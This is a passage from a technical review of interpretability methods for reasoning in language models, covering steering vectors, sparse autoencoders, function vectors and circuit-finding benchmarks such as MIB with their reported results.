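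These differences are in the text the models write. The researchers clustered ordinary Phi-4's activations as it read both models' solutions, so the comparison cannot show how further training changed Phi-4-Reasoning's own activations. Lippl and colleagues also report that Phi-4-Reasoning combines vectors better than Phi-4 does. This is more direct evidence of an internal change, but it comes from the small graph tasks.

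### Reflection and backtracking without labels

Reasoning models often backtrack and reflect (recheck earlier steps). *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports vectors that increase backtracking or change how much uncertainty a model expresses. Researchers usually compute such vectors from labelled examples of a behaviour.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, tried to avoid choosing the behaviours in advance. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on activations from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, taking one activation at the line break that ends each step of the model's solutions. The training used no labels, but to find the features for reflection and backtracking, the researchers had GPT-5 label the steps and picked the features most active on each kind.

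They averaged the reflection features into one direction w of length one and changed the activation h to

h′ = h + α(w·h)w

Setting α = −1 removes the component of h along w, and setting α = 1 doubles it. On AIME 2025, the average number of reflection steps was 90.5 without steering, 73.6 with the component removed and 131.0 with it doubled. Steering along the same direction also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions.

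The researchers found a second vector using a method that relied less on labels. They looked for features that make the model's next-token predictions more confident and added them together. The resulting vector cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Much of the reflection may have contributed little to the answers, though a test this small could miss a moderate loss of accuracy.

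Both interventions act after the model's last layer, at the line break between steps. No later layer processes the change, so it can only alter the first token of the next step. Without steering, that token was often "Wait" or "Alternatively", and with the confidence vector it was more often part of a calculation. The unmodified model then generates the rest of the step. These results show how much the first token affects what follows, but they don't locate a representation that carries out reflection.

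Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 4.66 points, with 13.69% fewer tokens, when they combined three confidence features with strengths learned separately for each question. Part of this gain may come from the extra optimisation. Learning strengths for three arbitrary features in the same way would show how much.

### Steering a base model towards a reasoning model

An ambitious use of such vectors is to try to turn a base model into a reasoning model without changing its weights. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers. Four were trained by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training.

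For each reasoning model, the researchers trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on activations averaged over sentences. Each feature serves as a category, such as "problem decomposition" or "performing calculations". With so few features, the categories were fairly stable. In one model, 93% of the features recurred when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start, compared with about 30% for large SAEs.

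They then trained one vector per category to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. The resulting hybrid writes a solution as follows.

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the SAE assigns the reasoning model's activation to a category.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's residual stream, at a strength that a small network predicts. The steered base model then chooses the token.

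The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table gives results on MATH-500 for six of the pairs.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 5% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 6% |
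| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | 13% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ 32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

Across three maths benchmarks, the hybrids closed 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but that figure appears to include QwQ. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The three 32B pairs are the fairest comparison because they share a base model. In those pairs, steering added 21 points with Open-Reasoner-Zero but only 5 with each of the other two.

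Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps that the base model can already perform, while distillation adds new steps. The low scores for distillation are weaker evidence than the high scores for reinforcement learning because, as the researchers acknowledge, the vectors may be too limited to reproduce a teacher model's style.

### How much of the gain belongs to the vector

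The hybrid also runs the full reasoning model at every token to decide where to steer and in which category. Ablations on two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning help separate these contributions. The complete method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random vectors of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the 32B model and lowered accuracy for the 1.5B model.

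The learned directions are therefore necessary, but most of the gain also depends on the reasoning model's choice of category. These losses do not add up to 100%, so we cannot attribute a fixed share of the gain to the vectors alone. The experiment supports the claim that a few directions are enough to redirect the base model at the right moments, but it does not show that the base model could find those moments itself.

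The base models received a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the reasoning models also received an instruction to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues kept the base models' prompt minimal so that it would not itself encourage reasoning, but a better prompt might have produced some of the same gain.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) show in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* how large such an effect can be. They kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fixed and used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer. The steered model, which runs without a separate reasoning model alongside it, averaged 42.9% on six maths benchmarks, almost as much as a fully trained model (43.8%). The unsteered model averaged 14.3% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as the steered model did, but 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token. Changing only how the unsteered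 model picks its tokens therefore produces more than a third of the apparent gain.

A vector trained for the last layer alone reached 29.4% accuracy. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its solution with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without a vector, raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama-3.1 8B the favoured first word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. Vectors in the middle layers did better, reaching up to about 40% in the Qwen model, so the change in first word cannot explain the whole improvement.

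### Negation as a hard case

Reasoning also requires applying an operation correctly to new combinations of words. Linguists and philosophers call this ability systematicity, and negation is a simple test of it. To understand "I do not call customer service often", a reader has to find "not" and work out its scope, the part of the sentence it affects.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted function vectors and task vectors from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B for two tasks, finding the negation word in a sentence and finding its scope. They tested only sentences the model handled correctly when given ten examples, so a failure means the vector lacks something the examples provided. For finding the negation word, the best vectors restored about 90% of performance in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For finding the scope, vectors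 restored between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the answer format.

The difficulty may arise partly because writing out the scope takes several tokens. But in GPT-J, the vectors also had little effect in a format that required only the last word of the scope. Task vectors generally did better on scope than function vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacing an activation can overwrite earlier results that adding a vector leaves in place.

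The models were also unreliable when given examples. When asked for the last word of the scope, GPT-J was right 24.5% of the time and Qwen3-4B 32.6%, while a simple heuristic scored 56.9%. Some of the correct answers may come from shortcuts that differ from sentence to sentence, which one average vector could not restore. The result still fits the trouble vectors had with counting and mixed tasks. A vector works best when it only has to select an operation, and less well when the examples also determine how to apply that operation to the parts of an input.

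### Starting a procedure and explaining it

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest case of a vector that depends on mechanisms elsewhere in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They ran the base model Llama-3.1 8B on solutions written by its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They then computed a steering vector from the base model's layer 10 activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each episode of backtracking.

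Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding it to the base model had no such effect, nor did adding a similar vector taken from the distilled model (cosine similarity 0.74) to the base model. Both models therefore represent something along this direction, but only the distilled model responds to it by backtracking. The vector does not favour the word "wait" when the output layer decodes it directly, so the distilled model's later layers must do more than pass it on.

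This qualifies the contrast Venhoff and colleagues draw, because even distillation can use a direction that already exists. Most of the mechanism is still unknown. The direction was active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it did. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

Sinii and colleagues went a step further and traced a vector through the last block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding the vector to the queries or keys of any one head made little difference, but adding it to the values of one particular head recovered its full effect. This does not mean that the head moves information between tokens. If the vector adds the same amount d to every value, and the attention weights a₁ to aₙ sum to one, the head's output becomes

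a₁(v₁ + d) + … + aₙ(vₙ + d) = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ + d

The head adds the vector d wherever it attends. The vector then acts through the MLP layer and directly on the output, where it favours words such as "calculations" over "solution". In Llama-3.1 8B, no single head accounted for the effect.

That is a circuit-style account of how a vector changes the choice of words, but other parts of the model do the maths. The same is true in the travelling salesman problem. The nearest-city vector is identical whichever city is nearest, so it cannot encode which city to choose. Other parts of the model must track the visited cities, read the remaining distances and find the smallest.

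A circuit analysis would try to identify those parts. It could begin by injecting the vector and using path patching to find which later heads respond to it, then changing one distance in the prompt to see which heads alter the choice of city. Lippl and colleagues did not attempt this, and the other studies of steering did not search for the circuit that carries out a procedure once a vector has started it.

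## Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Most of the experiments so far used different models, prompts and measures of success, so their scores are not comparable. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests some of the methods under fixed conditions. Its main tasks cover indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple choice and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenge part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The final scores come from a private test set, and its indirect object examples contain names that are not in the public data.

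MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or edges by importance, and the benchmark checks how well the top-ranked ones perform the task without the rest of the model. In the causal-variable track, researchers name an intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition, and the method must find where in an activation the model stores it.

The two tracks measure different things, so a high score in one says little about the other. Sparse autoencoders are tested only in the second track, and function vectors in neither. A researcher could submit the FV heads as a ranking, but these heads matter for prompts that contain examples, and MIB's prompts contain none. The results therefore rank methods only within each track and don't show how circuits, function vectors and SAEs compare with one another.

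### Scoring circuits of many sizes

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on its size, so MIB tests nine circuits from each ranking, containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model's edges. For each circuit, it replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size and computes two scores. The area score (CPR, for circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The distance score (CMD, for circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

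If faithfulness is 0.5 over half of the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half, the area is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but the distance is 0.5. The area score suits finding parts that help the model answer correctly, while the distance score suits finding everything that affects its answer, including parts that work against the correct one.

With a random ranking, the circuit's score stays near 0 until the circuit contains half of the model, then rises to 1 as the rest is added. This gives an area of about 0.25 and a distance of about 0.75. The table shows the areas and distances that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported for Llama-3.1 8B in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Integrated gradients are the averaged gradients that Marks and colleagues used for feature circuits. They are computed by varying either the input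 or the activations.

| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.85 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.09 | 0.80 / 0.11 | 0.82 / 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 2.08 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 1.05 / 0.14 | 1.04 / 0.11 | 0.98 / 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 1.60 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.79 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.37 |
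| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.42 / – | 0.39 / – | 1.87 / – | 0.26 / – | 0.26 / – |
| Edge selection (shared task) | 2.39 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.01 | 1.22 / 0.45 | – | – |
| Random | – / 0.74 | – / 0.75 | – / 0.74 | – / 0.74 | – / 0.74 |

The two numbers in a cell must describe different circuits. If the average faithfulness is 2.08, the average distance from 1 must be at least 1.08, but the table gives 0.01. Presumably the area score uses circuits made of the parts that do most to make the right answer more likely, while the distance score uses circuits that also include parts that make it much less likely.

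Mueller and colleagues concluded that the best ways to find circuits are attribution methods and mask optimisation, which trains a weight for each component instead of estimating its effect. In the table, the distance between circuit and model grows with task difficulty. On arithmetic the best circuits match the model almost perfectly at every size, but on the harder science questions no method gets below 0.18. Results also depend on whether a method ranks whole components or edges. Ranking whole components instead of edges with integrated gradients gives the highest area in the table for multiple choice, but does no better than chance on the science questions.

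### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching, and used attribution scores as the starting point for a slower mask-learning method. Combining the two ideas gave an area of 2.43 on the indirect object task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients alone. However, the team submitted results for only three of the eleven model-task pairs, all with the two smallest models.

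A second team kept the usual attribution scores but changed how it built circuits from them. An edge can help on one set of prompts and hurt on another, so the team resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose effect changed sign. It also fixed the proportion of helpful edges. This method, listed as "edge selection" in the table, usually did well on both scores. On multiple choice in Llama, however, it beat integrated gradients on edges by area but did much worse by distance.

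The third team scored whole paths from input to output. On the indirect-object task, its method nearly matched GPT-2 (a distance of 0.02) but not Qwen (0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is best on both scores. They did not compare running times.

The ranking may also change outside the benchmark. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends attribution patching with integrated gradients as its default. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared this method with ACDC, a slower search that removes one edge at a time, on a task that is not in MIB. In the four largest of the five models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while integrated-gradients circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. Integrated gradients needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to produce a faithful circuit. Because this difference appears only in small circuits, a ranking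 averaged over all circuit sizes can miss it.

### A new leader and the problem of overshoot

By September 2026 the leader in the circuit track was a mask-learning method by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*. Its average area was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Earlier mask-learning methods had to train a separate mask for every circuit size. Matryoshka attribution learns one score s for each component and uses it for all sizes. At each training step it draws a random budget k and gives every component the weight

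α = σ(s + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is the constant that makes the weights add up to k. The component's value becomes α times its own value plus 1 − α times its value on the counterfactual prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to keep the model's answer right.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1 their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and with a budget of 2 they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget and the order stays the same, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

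An average area of 5.6 is hard to interpret as a measure of how well the circuits explain the model. The complete model has a faithfulness of exactly 1 and carries a quarter of the weight in the score, so the partial circuits' preference for the right answer must average about seven times the complete model's. Theirs is higher because they leave out components that normally reduce that preference.

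Arora and colleagues point out this flaw in the area score themselves. They also note that the score measures size on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate it. On MIB's grid of sizes, circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer account for about 1.4% of the weight, and those with at least 20% account for 85%. They therefore propose a compactness score, which counts how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one and spaces the sizes logarithmically. Their method is still among the best on this measure, but integrated gradients sometimes does slightly better unless training also favours small circuit sizes.

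Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, attribute most of Matryoshka attribution's lead in area to overshoot, both on MIB and on 15 pairings of their own. They developed a rival method, JuntaLearner, so they have an interest in the result. On MIB's public test set, an untuned run of JuntaLearner did better than Matryoshka attribution on distance but worse on area. When they gave more weight to small circuits, Matryoshka attribution was again more faithful, so overshoot does not explain its whole advantage.

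Matryoshka attribution and JuntaLearner also optimise different things. The first learns which components to keep, whereas the second learns which sets of components do the most damage when patched together. JuntaLearner patches sets because of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a patched one. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, ordinary patching had an effect of only 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, which would make the backups look more important. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held varying groups of later components at their normal values to prevent this compensation, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. However, their default settings for all three models skip this step, so the method's results come mainly from testing components in sets.

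They also measure how much removing a circuit harms performance on other tasks, which MIB does not. This matters particularly for reasoning, because a circuit for addition could score well on faithfulness even if it consists largely of parts that the model needs for every task.

### Finding a variable with distributed alignment search

The second track starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1, carries 1 and gets 91. If the carry came from 12 + 34 instead, where it is 0, the answer would be 81. A method succeeds if it finds a part of the activation that holds only the carry, so that transplanting this part from the prompt with 12 + 34 into the prompt with 27 + 64 makes the model answer 81.

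Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where to make the transplant. It assumes that the variable occupies a few directions in the activation, which need not line up with any individual coordinate. If V is a matrix whose columns are these directions, at right angles and of length one, the new activation is

h′ = h + VVᵀ(h₂ − h)

where h comes from the prompt being changed and h₂ from the other prompt. Training adjusts V by gradient descent until the model gives the answers that the hypothesis predicts. For example, let h = (1, 2), h₂ = (3, 1) and V be the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The two activations measure 2.2 and 2.6 along V, so DAS adds 0.4 times the direction and gets (1.24, 2.32). Everything at right angles to V stays as it was.

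The simpler alternative is to learn a mask that selects which coordinates to transplant. In this example, the mask could swap the 1 for a 3 or the 2 for a 1, but could not move along a diagonal. MIB applies the same kind of mask to raw coordinates, principal components and SAE features, so this comparison is the fairest test of whether SAE features are better units. The table gives the percentage of transplants in Llama-3.1 8B that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first three columns cover edits to facts about cities, such as changing Paris's continent without changing its language.

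| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Position of the answer | Answer letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
| Mask on raw coordinates | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| Mask on principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) |
| Mask on SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
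| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

DAS leads on all six variables, and SAE features do worse than raw coordinates on all six. In Gemma-2, SAE features are ahead by one point at the best layer for three variables and behind otherwise. DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it learns its directions from labelled examples of the variable, while an SAE learns its dictionary from ordinary text. But the masks on raw coordinates and SAE features use the same labels, so supervision does not explain why SAE features do worse than raw coordinates. Part of the reason may be that choosing among thousands of features is harder than choosing among the original coordinates, especially for multiple choice, which has only 110 training examples.

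No method reliably finds the carry, the variable closest to a reasoning step. Even DAS succeeds in only 65% of cases at Llama's best layer and 35% at Gemma's. Either the methods are missing the carry, or the models do not add the way people do at school. The second explanation is plausible because the attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku contained no carry.

One team entered this track of the shared task and submitted two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. In Llama, the simpler extension raised the averages for continent, country and language to 84, 70 and 72, but scored 53 on the carry, no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find a variable that the model does not contain, so higher scores here need further checks.

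### Sparse features and neurons in circuits

SAE features had looked better in circuits than in MIB's second track. Marks and colleagues, for example, needed far fewer features than neurons for subject-verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier work treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons, but the layer's second matrix has already mixed the values by then, so there is little reason for these coordinates to align with anything meaningful. The values before the mixing are more likely to do so because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

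On the same four kinds of sentence in Llama-3.1 8B, circuits made of the values before the mixing were about 100 times smaller than those made of the outputs. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when nodes were ranked by integrated gradients. Using a different attribution method, RelP, eliminated this difference. RelP treats the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts as fixed for a given prompt, so it needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them had nearly the same effect as ablating everything.

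Better attribution therefore removed a difference that had seemed to come from the choice of unit. The researchers repeated the test, first done on grammatical agreement, with a two-step question that asks for the capital of the state containing a given city. In the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, they found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changed the answer by steering them. Lindsey and colleagues had found features for the same steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the two models differ, these results show that both neurons and features can reveal an intermediate step, but not which does so better.

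### Simple baselines for steering and detection

SAEs have also done worse than simpler methods on tasks that don't involve circuits. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a method can detect a given concept in text and steer a model towards it. In Gemma-2 models, SAEs were not competitive at either task. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods used the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept.

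The same year, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear classifiers at recognising harmful requests, particularly on kinds of data not in the training set. They therefore made SAE research a lower priority.

All these tests start with a concept that people have already named and can label. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs are the wrong tool for such tasks, because researchers with labels can train a direction for the concept directly. It recommends using SAEs to suggest concepts that nobody thought to label. This fits how researchers found the separate features for detecting and executing a task, which no one had specified in advance. The argument is harder to test, since there are no known correct answers to check discoveries against,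 and researchers must still intervene on the model to show that it uses a proposed concept.

### Neurons, features and vectors on the same maths problems

Direct comparisons on long reasoning are rare. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several steering methods on the same problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comparison included a control vector, a steering vector computed from contrasting pairs of prompts, but did not include circuits or function vectors.

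The researchers' own method, integrated policy gradient, ranks components by their effect on a whole solution. The model writes out solutions, and those with a correct final answer get a reward. The method traces the reward back through the probability of every token to the activations, and averages the gradient between zero and each activation's actual value. Ordinary attribution patching needs a single answer token, so this is one way to apply circuit methods to long texts. The researchers then multiplied the activations of the top-ranked components, either coordinates of the residual stream ("neurons") or SAE features.

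| Intervention | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 24.8% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Random neurons | 63.2% | 26.8% | 41.4% | 27.8% |
| Control vector | 62.6% | 28.8% | 40.0% | 28.8% |
| SAE features near reasoning words | 64.0% | 25.8% | 41.8% | 26.8% |
| Neurons, ranked by policy gradient | 65.8% | 33.3% | 42.4% | 27.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by policy gradient | 66.0% | 35.4% | 44.0% | 29.8% |

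The method of choosing components mattered more than whether they were neurons or features. In Qwen, features ranked by policy gradient beat neurons ranked the same way by 0.2 and 2 points, and beat features chosen for their activity near reasoning words by 2 and almost 10 points.

In Llama, the random neurons used as a control raised the GPQA score by more than the neurons that the policy gradient selected. Both unmodified models scored about as well as guessing among four options. An improvement on this benchmark therefore need not involve reasoning. Li and colleagues also searched over settings for the baselines and reported the best result, which may explain part of the random neurons' gain.

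Removing the features gave a clearer result. Setting them to zero cut Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while doing the same to random features cut it to 59.8%. On general instructions the score fell from 12.1 to 10.8, a slightly smaller drop than with random features, though a score that low has little room to fall. The features seem to matter more for maths than for other text, but the experiment does not show which step of a solution depends on them or how the features are connected.

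### What each approach requires

The amount of compute each approach needs is difficult to compare because the approaches divide the work differently. Scoring GPT-J's heads for function vectors takes 11,200 runs of the model per task, one for each combination of head and shuffled prompt. Attribution patching avoids most such runs. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, but researchers can then use the same dictionary for any task. The last row of the table gives the most demanding reasoning on which researchers have tried each approach, though the approach did not always explain that reasoning.

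| | Circuit analysis | Function vectors | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit found | Components or features, and usually their connections | One direction per task, summed from the outputs of a few heads | A dictionary of thousands to millions of directions |
| Data and supervision | Pairs of prompts with known answers | Few-shot prompts with known answers, and shuffled copies | Unlabelled text for training, then labels or contrasting texts to pick features |
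| Cost | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair for estimates, or one run per component or edge for exact values | One run per head and shuffled prompt, then a single addition | Training a dictionary for each place in the model, then little per task |
| What counts as success | The circuit does the task when everything else is ablated | The model does the task without examples | Accurate reconstruction from few features that people can interpret and that change behaviour |
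| Largest reasoning task tested | Written deductions, explained one decision at a time (Nguyen and colleagues) | Steps in travelling-salesman solutions (Lippl and colleagues) | Steering on competition maths and graduate-level science (Galichin and colleagues) |
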